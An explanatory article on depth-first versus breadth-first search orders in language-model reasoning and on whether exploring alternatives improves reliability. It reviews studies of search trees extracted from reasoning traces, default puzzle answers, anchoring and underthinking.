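# Depth-first and breadth-first reasoning in language and multimodal models, and whether exploring alternatives makes answers more reliable

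## What it means to reason depth-first or breadth-first

Depth-first search and breadth-first search are two orders in which to work through a problem that branches. Depth-first search follows one option to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search moves every option forward by one step before going deeper on any. The idea of problem solving as search goes back to Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Researchers now apply these terms to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of the interest is practical, because a model that keeps several possibilities open before settling on one might give more reliable answers than a model that commits to its first idea. Some researchers also suspect that models trained to reason at length about images settle on one interpretation too early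 and get facts wrong as a result.

### Chains and trees

A *chain-of-thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains, often with self-correction, before answering, and these models don't need worked examples. A *chat model* answers directly or after brief reasoning. Either kind may be *multimodal*, meaning it takes images or video as well as text.

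The usual explanation for the benefit is that a model conditions each new token on everything before it, so later steps can use earlier results. Earlier mistakes can influence later steps in the same way.

A chain of reasoning is one path among many possible ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player could begin with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is a *thought*, a step of reasoning treated as a move in a search. The player could also begin with many other equations, each leading to further choices. Together, the possibilities form a tree whose inner nodes are partial solutions and whose leaves are complete attempts. The partial solutions that can still be extended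 make up the *frontier*, and a search order is a rule for choosing which of them to extend next.

### What each order costs

A problem with four steps and three options at each step has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 complete paths and 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes, not counting the starting point.

Depth-first search completes its first path after four nodes. If that path fails, it *backtracks*, returning to an earlier point and taking the next option there. Mistakes at the top of the tree waste the most work. Each first choice and the nodes below it total 40 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and a search that cannot detect that the first choice was wrong will visit all 40 before it tries the second.

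Breadth-first search must visit all 39 nodes in the first three levels before it completes any full-length path, but it cannot get stuck in one branch. If the third option at the first step already solves the problem, breadth-first search finds it at the third node, while depth-first search, going left to right, visits 80 other nodes first. Depth-first search is faster on average if the only solution is equally likely to be any of the 81 full-length paths. It then reaches the solution after an average of 62 nodes, compared with 80 for breadth-first search.

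The larger difference is in memory. The textbook chapter *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies* shows that with b options per step and a current path of k steps, depth-first search keeps at most k(b − 1) other paths in memory, which is eight here. Breadth-first search holds 27 unfinished paths after the third step, and the number triples with every further step. With eight steps instead of four, depth-first search would keep 16 other paths, and breadth-first search would visit 3,279 nodes before completing a path. But breadth-first search always finds a solution if one exists, and finds the shortest first, whereas depth-first search can follow an endless branch and never find one. Iterative deepening is a compromise that runs depth-first search repeatedly with a growing depth limit. It still uses little memory and finds the shortest solution, but it repeats work (174 visits here instead of 120).

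*Beam search* makes breadth-first search practical on large trees by keeping only a fixed number of the best branches at each step and discarding the rest. With a beam width of two, the example takes 21 nodes, three at the first step and six at each later step. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, says the number of nodes grows roughly as beam width times depth, and notes that the search cannot return to a discarded branch.

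| Order | Nodes before the first complete path | Nodes for a full run | Paths held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 3 | 120 | current path and up to 8 others |
| Breadth-first | 39 | 120 | 27 after step three, up to 81 after step four |
| Beam, width 2 | 15 | 21 | 2 kept, 6 while ranking |

Choosing the "best" paths requires an *evaluator* to score partial or complete solutions. This can be the model itself, a trained verifier or a program. Beam search's entire advantage comes from the evaluator. In the example, beam search looks at six of the 81 complete paths, so if only one path is right and the evaluator is no better than chance, it would find that path about 7% of the time, the same as six random guesses. Search with language models can do even worse than that. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which the evaluator's scores track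 correctness only weakly, and more searching lowers accuracy because it finds more wrong solutions that the evaluator scores highly.

### What models do

Nobody can draw a language model's search tree in advance. As Sharon points out, the number of possible next thoughts grows exponentially with their length, so any search works with the few that the model proposes, and asking again at the same node brings different ones. This weakens the guarantees above, because a breadth-first search may check every proposal and still miss the right move if the model never proposed it.

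The simplest case is a chain without revision, in which the model writes one step after another until it reaches an answer. On the example tree, this is one descent through four nodes. It involves no search, because the model never returns to an option it passed over. An early mistake therefore goes uncorrected and can ruin the answer. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on hard Games of 24 in 2023, around 60% of its chains had already failed after the first equation, or about three words in. The chance of success also falls as the chain gets longer. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the model never repairs an error, a four-step chain succeeds 66% of the time and a twenty-step chain 12%.

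Reasoning models often attempt repairs by writing "wait", rejecting what they have just derived, and starting over from an earlier step. This partly resembles depth-first search with backtracking. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking as a move from the current state to an earlier one, which these models do. But a depth-first program keeps a list of untried options and works through it in order, while a model has only its own text so far, and may retry a path it has already rejected or never come back to an option it skipped.

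A model may also do better than the program, because if it recognises that its first step was the bad one, it can go straight back there without exhausting the other nodes underneath. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses mathematically how much this ability matters. If a model's reflections catch only late errors, revising inside one chain has no lasting advantage over making independent attempts, and can be worse. If they reliably catch early errors, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the depth of the problem, whereas the number of independent attempts needed would grow exponentially. These theorems are about an idealised model, so the benefit for a real one would depend on how well it locates its earliest mistake.

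*Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025) describes a multimodal system that generates its written reasoning by running an actual depth-first search. Each node in the search is a proposition, and restrictions on which tokens the model may generate ensure that it backtracks only to a step on its current path.

*Parallel sampling* means drawing several complete answers independently from the same model. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which each path starts from scratch and only the final answers are combined. Unlike breadth-first search, this procedure has no shared frontier and doesn't compare paths midway, so the samples are separate descents that may follow the same branch. On the example tree, breadth-first search always explores all three first options. If a model picks one of them 90% of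 the time, ten parallel samples will all take that option in about 35% of runs. The beam search in *LogicTrack* (2026), by contrast, maintains a set of partial reasoning paths and expands them together, layer by layer.

A model can also make its attempts in sequence, seeing the earlier ones each time. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares parallel and sequential attempts on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a majority vote over parallel samples did better than sequential attempts. This is evidence about whether attempts should influence one another, but it does not compare breadth-first with depth-first search, since neither method keeps a frontier.

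Authors do not use the search terms consistently. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* counts parallel sampling as an implicit form of backtracking, although no sample returns to an earlier point. "Depth-first" is the least consistently used. Applied to a model, it usually means that the model commits to one line of thought and develops it at length. A true depth-first search, run to completion, would visit all 81 paths, whereas a model that never considers a second interpretation makes one descent and stops. The label is therefore often loose, and people who use it as a criticism generally mean that the model searches too little, whatever the order.

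### Coverage and reliability

Several attempts at a problem are useful only if they can be reduced to one answer. The most common method is *self-consistency*, which samples several reasoning chains independently and returns the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. It works for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not for essays, since two essays are unlikely to be identical.

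*Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It never falls as k grows, since an extra attempt cannot remove a success, but it doesn't measure whether the user receives the correct attempt. In the Game of 24 experiment, a single GPT-4 chain succeeded 4% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9% of puzzles. At least one of the 100 chains was correct for 49% of puzzles, so on about 40% of puzzles the model produced a correct answer that the vote did not select.

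The successes behind the 49% must have clustered on some puzzles, while on the others the model kept making the same sorts of error. If every chain had had the same 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 independent chains would have solved about 98% of the puzzles at least once. These percentages come from a 2023 model, but the gap between finding the right answer in some sample and delivering it to the user does not depend on the model's age. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. Ten samples include the right answer with 89% probability, and twenty with 99%. But as samples are added, a vote among them becomes more likely to select the wrong answer, so the user would be better off with a single sample. A program that checks arithmetic could pick out the right answer if the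 question were arithmetic, but no such program exists for most questions about the world or about a photograph.

Reliability concerns the answer the user gets, and it covers several properties. A model can have one without another. *Truthfulness* means giving answers that match the facts, even when a prompt or image suggests a false one. For example, if a user asks for the colour of the dog in a photograph without a dog, a truthful model replies that there is no dog. *Robustness* means keeping the right answer when the input is reworded, misleading or incomplete. A model that gets a problem right in one phrasing and wrong in another is not robust, even if its average score is high.

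*Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's stated or computed confidence and its actual accuracy. For example, a model might give 100 answers with 90% confidence and get 70 right, then give another 100 with 60% confidence and get 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points. Confidence can be computed as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, but this is reliable only to the extent that agreement tracks correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times out of ten, this method assigns that answer 90% confidence, and drawing more samples only makes the estimate of that agreement rate more precise.

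## How to tell in which order a model searches

A language model keeps no list of open branches to inspect, so researchers have to infer its search order from what it writes or how it answers. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs search trees from the reasoning that models write during a board game. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) looks at which answer a model gives to a puzzle that has several correct ones.

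### Extracting a tree from written reasoning

The game is four-in-a-row on a grid of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell, and the first to line up four wins. This game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to play it from memory.

Chen and colleagues had 27 models play one another, four games per pair, for a total of 1,404 games. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, outsiders can see at most a summary of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which counts twice because it played at two levels of reasoning effort. These models produced 9,696 *traces*, each the full text of a model's reasoning on one turn.

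A judge model, GPT-5, then read each trace and arranged every move the player had explicitly considered into a tree. Suppose the player considers row 2, column 4, names two cells where the opponent might reply, and briefly mentions row 0, column 3. The tree then has two nodes at depth one for the player's own candidate moves and two at depth two for the replies to the first candidate.

To check the judge, a person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand. The judge's tree agreed with the person's on maximum depth in 98.6% of traces, on the number of first moves in 87.9%, and on the set of nodes in 84.3%. The whole tree, including how the nodes were connected, matched exactly in 75%. Trees that didn't match typically differed by one node. The judge missed more nodes at greater depths (it found 84% at depth four, against 97% at depth one), but it also added wrong nodes there about as often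 as it missed real ones, so it didn't make the trees systematically shallower.

The models' search trees were shallow. Maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves across models, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research put human players at 4 to 6, but the comparison is rough because nobody can observe a person's search tree directly. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the human figures come from a computer model fitted to people's moves, and that those players had hours of continuous practice. A language model might also look further ahead than its written reasoning shows.

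Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Its weights were the same in both settings, so the extra deliberation probably caused some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues used a regression to predict each model's win rate from its search depth and its breadth, meaning the number of first moves it considered. Breadth predicted wins (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth did not (−0.015, p = 0.82). The regression could have missed a small benefit from depth because it had only fourteen data points and the models that searched deeper also tended to search more broadly.

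Chen and colleagues treat depth as a sign of depth-first search and breadth as a sign of breadth-first search. But depth and breadth describe the shape of a tree, not the order in which a model built it. Complete runs of either search visit the same nodes. The judge also merged repeated visits to a move into one node, which removes the record of when a model left a branch and came back.

### Which part of the tree decides the move

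A model may write down a line of play and then ignore it. To find out which parts of the tree mattered, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for turning a tree into a move. All four use a function h(s) that scores a board position s:

h(s) = w₀ × (own centrality − opponent's centrality) + Σ wᵢ × (a × own count of pattern i − b × opponent's count of pattern i)

Centrality rewards pieces near the middle of the board. The patterns are unblocked lines with two, three or four pieces, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to each model's moves. The factor (a or b) for the player about to move equals a fitted number C, and the other factor equals 1. The rules differ in how they compute the value V of a candidate move from these scores. In the table, s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the extracted tree.

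| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Full-tree | V(s) = h(s) at the end of a branch; otherwise max V(s′) if the model moves next, min V(s′) if the opponent does |
| Myopic | V(s) = h(s) for the position right after the candidate move |
| Discount | V(s) = h(s) at the end of a branch; otherwise (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′), or γ min V(s′) if the opponent moves next |
| No-tree | V(s) = h(s) for every legal move, whether or not the trace mentions it |

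Each rule then gives candidate i the probability exp V(sᵢ) / Σ exp V(sⱼ). Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. The board after A scores 3, but the two replies in the trace lead to boards that score 1 and −2. The board after B scores 2, and its one reply leads to a board that scores 1. Under the full-tree rule, the opponent chooses the best reply, so A is worth −2, B is worth 1, and B gets a probability of 95%. The myopic rule uses only the scores right after each move, 3 and 2, and gives A a probability of 73%. A model that plays A here acts as if it had ignored the reply that leads to −2, even though that reply is in its trace.

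The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the actual move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the discount rule, γ controls how much deeper positions count, and its fitted value was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one, so the candidates listed in a trace carry information about the choice. In earlier research with a similar scoring function, by contrast, tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

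A scoring function designed around human play might favour shallow evaluation, so Chen and colleagues refitted the rules using plain counts of every combination of pieces in a line of four cells instead. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but γ was no longer zero for three of them and reached 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Deeper positions may therefore influence the choices of a few models.

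A myopic player can still block three enemy pieces in an open line without simulating the next move, because the function h includes the opponent's threats already on the board. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the written reasoning to test whether it caused the move, since a good fit doesn't prove that it did. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph in traces from three models with the candidate move discussed and the depth of every move simulated. They then removed some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that had written them as its own reasoning, and had it choose a move immediately. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision so that the model couldn't copy its answer.

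| Removed from the trace | Move changed, chosen branch (three models) | Move changed, largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% | – |
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the model's own move restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs on deeper moves restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

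The discussion of the chosen move clearly matters, and restoring its shallowest part brings back nearly all the original decisions. The lookahead may still have influenced those decisions, because the restored paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which name only the model's own move but may rest on replies the model worked through earlier. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also found that artificial edits to reasoning have small and unstable effects in decision tasks, compared with letting the model rewrite the text from a given point and selecting a continuation with the desired property. The near-zero effect of the deeper paragraphs is therefore weaker evidence than the large effect of removing a branch.

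### Inferring the order from the answer

The second method needs no trace. For example, in a small puzzle, Ana, Ben and Cara each take a different room. The rooms are red, green and blue, and Cara cannot take blue, so four arrangements are possible. A depth-first program assigns a room to one person at a time, tries the rooms in the order listed, and stops at the first complete arrangement.

If the program takes people alphabetically, it gives Ana the red room and Ben the green one, which leaves only blue for Cara. It then backs up, gives Ben blue instead, and gives Cara green. If it starts with the person who has the fewest options, it gives Cara red, Ana green and Ben blue, and never has to back up. Reversing the list of rooms changes the result again.

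| People taken in order of | Rooms tried in order | First complete arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | red, green, blue | Ana red, Ben blue, Cara green |
| Fewest options | red, green, blue | Ana green, Ben blue, Cara red |
| Fewest options | blue, green, red | Ana blue, Ben red, Cara green |

Each search order predicts a different answer, so giving a model the same puzzle many times can show which prediction its answers match. Hou and Tang tested six open-weight models this way on 72 abstract puzzles with five entities and five values, and on 48 logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark with some clues removed. Each puzzle had two to six solutions, and each model received each puzzle 32 times.

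The models strongly favoured one solution, which Hou and Tang call the default. On abstract puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent answer's share of valid answers was 28 to 47 percentage points higher than the roughly 26% expected if a model chose evenly. Any two models shared a default on 63% to 91% of the abstract puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

Of eight candidate procedures, starting with the fewest options best explained the answers on this first set of puzzles. Hou and Tang then prepared 48 new puzzles in four versions each and fixed all predictions before running the models. Where the two orders predicted different answers, fewest options first matched more responses than name order in all six models, by 26 to 45 points. It also predicted the most common answer in 63% to 69% of the 192 versions, compared with 21% for a random guess.

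In the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely, 42% to 48% of responses matched a fewest-options-first order and 11% to 16% matched name order, so about 40% matched neither. The models may also be responding to how often the prompt mentions an entity rather than how many options it has. Each fact in these puzzles rules out one option and mentions one entity, so the entity with the fewest options is also the one mentioned most. When repeated facts changed the number of mentions but not the number of options, all four models tested followed the number of options. When a single fact left an entity with two options and only one mention, only the two GPT-OSS models clearly followed the number of options.

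Changing the order in the prompt gives more direct evidence. When Hou and Tang reversed the lists of values in the ZebraLogic puzzles, the share of answers matching the solution predicted for the new order rose by 30 to 52 percentage points in all six models. They also told five of the models which order to follow, which raised the share of answers matching the solution that order reaches first. The increase was 39 to 91 points on the abstract puzzles and 27 to 80 on ZebraLogic.

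### Other solutions remain within reach

A model that nearly always gives one answer might be unable to find the others. Hou and Tang tested this by adding facts that leave only one solution. In the room puzzle, adding "Ben takes green" would force Ana to take blue and Cara red. On puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the rarest group of solutions in only 4% to 10% of ordinary responses. When added facts left only one solution, the models gave it 95% to 100% of the time.

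An added fact also makes a puzzle easier, so this result doesn't show that a model considered the rare solution when it answered freely. But models could often find alternatives without such help. When four models had to give a different solution from their first, the two answers together covered 56% to 75% of the possible solutions.

If a model's default answer is the first solution that an ordered search reaches, changing the order between requests should produce more varied answers. Hou and Tang measure variety as 1 / (B × Σq²), where B is the number of solutions and q is each solution's share of the valid answers. A model scores 100% when it gives all solutions equally often. With four solutions, a model that splits its answers evenly between two of them scores 50%.

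Shuffling the facts and relabelling the values at random raised variety by 28 to 43 points on the abstract puzzles. On those with six solutions, the variety of Qwen3-1.7B's answers rose from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6, while its share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Shuffling raised variety by 13 to 31 points on ZebraLogic. Writing a random search order into the prompt raised it by 26 to 49 points on the abstract puzzles and 11 to 44 on ZebraLogic. Across both methods and both kinds of puzzle, the loss of valid answers stayed within limits set in advance in 21 of 22 comparisons.

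Asking the model to choose a solution at random barely changed variety on the abstract puzzles, by between −3 and +2 points. The search explanation predicts this, because the request doesn't change the order of the facts and values, so the model still reaches the same solution first.

Scheduling problems were an exception. Hou and Tang gave the six models problems with several possible meeting times, and five favoured the earliest. Shuffling the participants, their busy periods and the days did not increase variety in any model, probably because the earliest time stays the same whatever the order, although the study didn't test this. Giving the candidate times in a random order raised variety by 14 to 53 points, but in four models it reduced the number of valid answers too much.

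The fewest-options rule also failed to predict the default in trip planning, and in a graph-colouring task it beat the alternative only for the two GPT-OSS models. Anyone using this method on a new kind of problem therefore has to find out which order matters there.

### How far the evidence reaches

Neither method observes the computation inside a model. Chen and colleagues can extract only what a model writes, and Hou and Tang present their rule as a way to predict answers, not as a description of how a model reaches them. In the room puzzle, a model could fill the most constrained place first without searching and still give the answer that the fewest-options search predicts.

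The models' written reasoning is weak evidence that they search. Hou and Tang counted how many dead ends their procedure would meet on each puzzle. In two models, reasoning was about 2% longer for each dead end, but there was no clear effect in a third. In 41 of 71 responses, the first value the model tried in its text was the one the procedure would try first.

A model can also settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer partway through a trace, and compared them with a second language model that read only the text. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the probes could predict answers to easy recall questions long before the text revealed them. On such questions, a passage that appears to weigh alternatives may come after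 the model has settled. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B a gap remained, though it was smaller than on the recall questions.

However, visible changes of direction can reflect real changes in the model's favoured answer. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probes also detected large shifts in that answer. Individual backtracks coincided less consistently with the moment of a shift.

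The abstract puzzles seem closer to the hard questions than to the easy ones. Hou and Tang cut reasoning off at different points and let the model continue 16 times from each. This roughly locates *commitment*, the point after which a model's favoured answer no longer changes. Depending on the model and the number of solutions, the typical trace was 40% to 80% complete before at least 90% of continuations ended in the original answer. When four models had to answer without written reasoning, their share of valid answers also fell by 57 to 86 percentage points, although that test changed the prompt and the answer format too.

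Even where the text matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in mathematical reasoning by letting the model continue 50 times from every point. One trace contained two very similar sentences in which the model checked for errors. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. When language models judged importance from the text alone, the best score was about one-ninth of the highest that measurement noise would allow. Training them for the task helped considerably on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on correct ones.

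GPT-5's task in the four-in-a-row study was easier, because it only had to record which moves a trace mentioned. But the finding means that a tree extracted from text is not enough on its own to tell which branch determined the move. Part of a search may also happen in a model's hidden states and never appear in the text. Both studies used text-only problems, so they don't show in what order a multimodal model considers different readings of an image.

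### Why wide trees and depth-first answers are compatible

Chen and colleagues link winning to breadth, while the models in Hou and Tang's study answer as if they searched depth-first. These findings are compatible because a depth-first search can also produce a wide tree. For example, a model might consider eight candidate moves one at a time, writing down the likely reply to each before going on to the next. The extracted tree would have a breadth of eight and a depth of only two, even though the model searched depth-first.

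The two tasks also differ in how much a model needs to compare alternatives. In a puzzle, any complete arrangement that satisfies the facts is correct, so a model can stop at the first one it finds. Every complete answer to the abstract puzzles also lies at the same depth, because all five entities need a value. In four-in-a-row, a player usually has no proof that a promising move is right, so it has to compare candidates, and considering more of them lowers the risk of overlooking a good one. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between the models cannot fully explain the contrast.

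## Whether models consider too few alternatives

When people say reasoning models explore too little, they may mean any of three faults. A model may name too few hypotheses at the start, leave a promising line of reasoning before testing it, or repeat the same line of reasoning. The remedies conflict, because making a model switch ideas less often so that it doesn't abandon good ones can also keep it stuck on bad ones.

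The earlier Game of 24 puzzle, with 4, 9, 10 and 13, illustrates the difference. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 can lead to the solution, but starting with 10 + 13 = 23 cannot, because no arithmetic on 4, 9 and 23 gives 24.

| Fault | How it looks in a trace | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hypotheses | The model starts with 10 + 13 = 23 and keeps rearranging 4, 9 and 23 without questioning that step | Share of traces that a judge labels as fixed on one idea |
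| Leaving too soon | The model writes 13 − 9 = 4, then "alternatively", and starts afresh without trying 10 − 4 | Number of switches, or abandoned steps that could still have led to the answer |
| Repetition | The model works out 23 + 9 − 4 = 28, moves on, and later works it out again | Repeated states or sequences of moves |

### Too few hypotheses

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) measured *anchoring*, in which a model fixes on one hypothesis early and neglects the others. Six open-weight models received alerts from faulty cloud software and had to list the three likeliest causes. A judge model, GPT-5, labelled the reasoning errors in 3,073 traces. Where it found anchoring, the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%. This doesn't prove that anchoring causes wrong diagnoses, because a difficult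 case could lead to both. Repetition and failure to update a belief were also among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis.

Qwen 3 32B often missed the faulty component even when it had to name three possible causes. When given all the data in one prompt, it included the faulty component among its three guesses 52% of the time on the easier of two systems, compared with 30% for random guessing, and 22% of the time on the harder one, compared with 5%.

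Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect directly in *TopoBench*, using grid puzzles. These included Bridges, where the player connects numbered islands, and Undead, where the player places monsters so that the number visible along mirrored lines of sight matches the clues. A judge model read 455 failed traces from DeepSeek V3.2 and found *premature commitment* in 32% of them, meaning that the model adopted a provably wrong configuration and kept to it for at least three steps.

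The researchers then planted this error. In the ordinary condition, DeepSeek V3.2 received roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and continued from there. In the test condition, it received a wrong start that did not yet break any obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead, with 300 puzzles of each kind. (The paper's introduction gives about 11 points for both, which conflicts with its own results for Bridges.)

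On hard boards, the judge found premature commitment in 14% of Bridges traces and 46% of Undead traces. If each case lowers accuracy as much as a planted wrong start does, eliminating them all would raise accuracy by about 3 points on Bridges and 5 on Undead. The model fails 60% of the hard Bridges boards and 90% of the hard Undead boards, so most failures would remain. This rough estimate could be too low, because wrong starts that a model chooses itself may be harder to escape than planted ones.

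The experiment also measures recovery more than exploration, since the model did not choose the wrong start. Advice to explore did little on hard Bridges puzzles, where none of 11 prompt variants, including instructions to plan and demonstrations of recovering from mistakes, significantly beat the ordinary prompt. Tools that reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, but that is only five more puzzles out of 50. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty on Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid.

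Evidence from simulated biology also suggests that too little exploration is only part of the problem. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models run experiments on networks of 20 invented genes to find one hidden fault. In 108 of 420 sessions, the model never manipulated the faulty component, and its diagnosis was wrong every time. These sessions account for roughly a third of all wrong diagnoses. In the rest, the model had manipulated the faulty component and still got the diagnosis wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 account for 89 of the 108 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.6 for only three.

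Each model was no more accurate in sessions where it ran more experiments. Sessions with more experiments than that model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In sessions where several causes fitted at first but experiments could tell them apart, models ran at least one such experiment 91% of the time, but diagnosed only 30% of those sessions correctly. In one session, a model tested gene G008 in three ways and every result counted against it, but fourteen experiments later the model still named G008 as the cause.

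To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete logs of earlier experiments and two candidate causes. When the log included the result each cause predicted for each experiment, the models picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to predict the results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could not reliably work out what each cause implied, even when given both causes.

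Newer models also draw conclusions that the evidence does not support. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, stories with data tables and questions about cause and effect. Some of the questions could not be answered from the data. The models recovered the causal structure of the stories almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that they could calculate an effect when they could not. They usually made this error because the story contained an *instrument*, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. An instrument does not determine the average effect without further assumptions. Even models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

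This error is a form of overcommitment, but it doesn't show how many alternatives a model considered. Repeated attempts show that models could often make the right judgement, even if they didn't make it every time. On the harder of two exams, GLM 5.3 passed 89.7% of the right-or-wrong tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 68.0% all three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 94.8% at least once and 86.6% all three times.

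Training may be one reason models settle on a single option. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on chains of equations that split into two branches at the first step. Only one branch led to the variable in the question, and the training solutions took it without explaining why. As training continued, single attempts became more accurate, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell. The models also became highly confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong. When the training solutions began by explaining the choice of branch, coverage over 32 attempts reached 100% and stayed there.

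The researchers call such unexplained choices "forks in the road". They found the same pattern in maths word problems with solutions in words or in code. Coverage held up better when the training data showed each problem solved both ways than when it showed half the problems solved in words and half in code. The missing alternatives were still in the models, since making the answers start from different likely first tokens recovered part of the coverage without retraining.

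### Leaving a promising line too soon

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced the term *underthinking* for switching between lines of reasoning without pursuing any far enough. It reported 418% more switches in wrong answers than in right ones. But this comparison can't show how many errors the switching caused, because hard problems produce more switches and more errors, and a model that has already found the answer has less need to keep switching.

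A stricter test is whether the abandoned line would have worked. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, built a training method on this test:

1. They split a trace wherever a step begins with a phrase such as "alternatively", or where the model's uncertainty about the next token is high on both sides of a break between steps. The second signal catches switches without a telltale word, such as a geometry solution that moves from angles to coordinates.
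2. They give the model the question and one of the resulting segments, and make words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to generate. The model therefore has to follow that line to an answer.
3. If the answer is right, they count the segment as promising. They then train the model to prefer the direct continuation over what it originally wrote after leaving the segment.

For a question Q and a promising segment T, let y⁺ be the direct continuation and y⁻ the original one. The training minimises

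−log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | Q, T) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | Q, T) − γ )

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, |y| is the text's length in tokens, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are fixed settings. The loss falls as the direct continuation's probability per token rises relative to the original's. Dividing by length matters because the direct continuation is usually much shorter.

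The table compares this method with two training-free ways of discouraging switches. One blocks words such as "wait" throughout. The other, Wang and colleagues' own remedy, makes switching words less likely for a while after each new thought begins. Accuracy is averaged over eight runs on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Unchanged | Words blocked | Wang and colleagues' remedy | SteadyThought | Tokens with SteadyThought, four benchmarks |
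|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 22.1% | 30.4% | 30.8% | −30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 64.6% | −34.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 49.2% | 62.5% | 64.6% | −19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% | −20.4% |

Blocking the words lowered accuracy in three of the four models, so at least some of the switches were useful. SteadyThought raised accuracy in all four models, but by only 2.5 to 6.7 points, or about one or two problems out of 30. The average gains across the four benchmarks, which also cover easier maths and programming, were 1.9 to 4.0 points.

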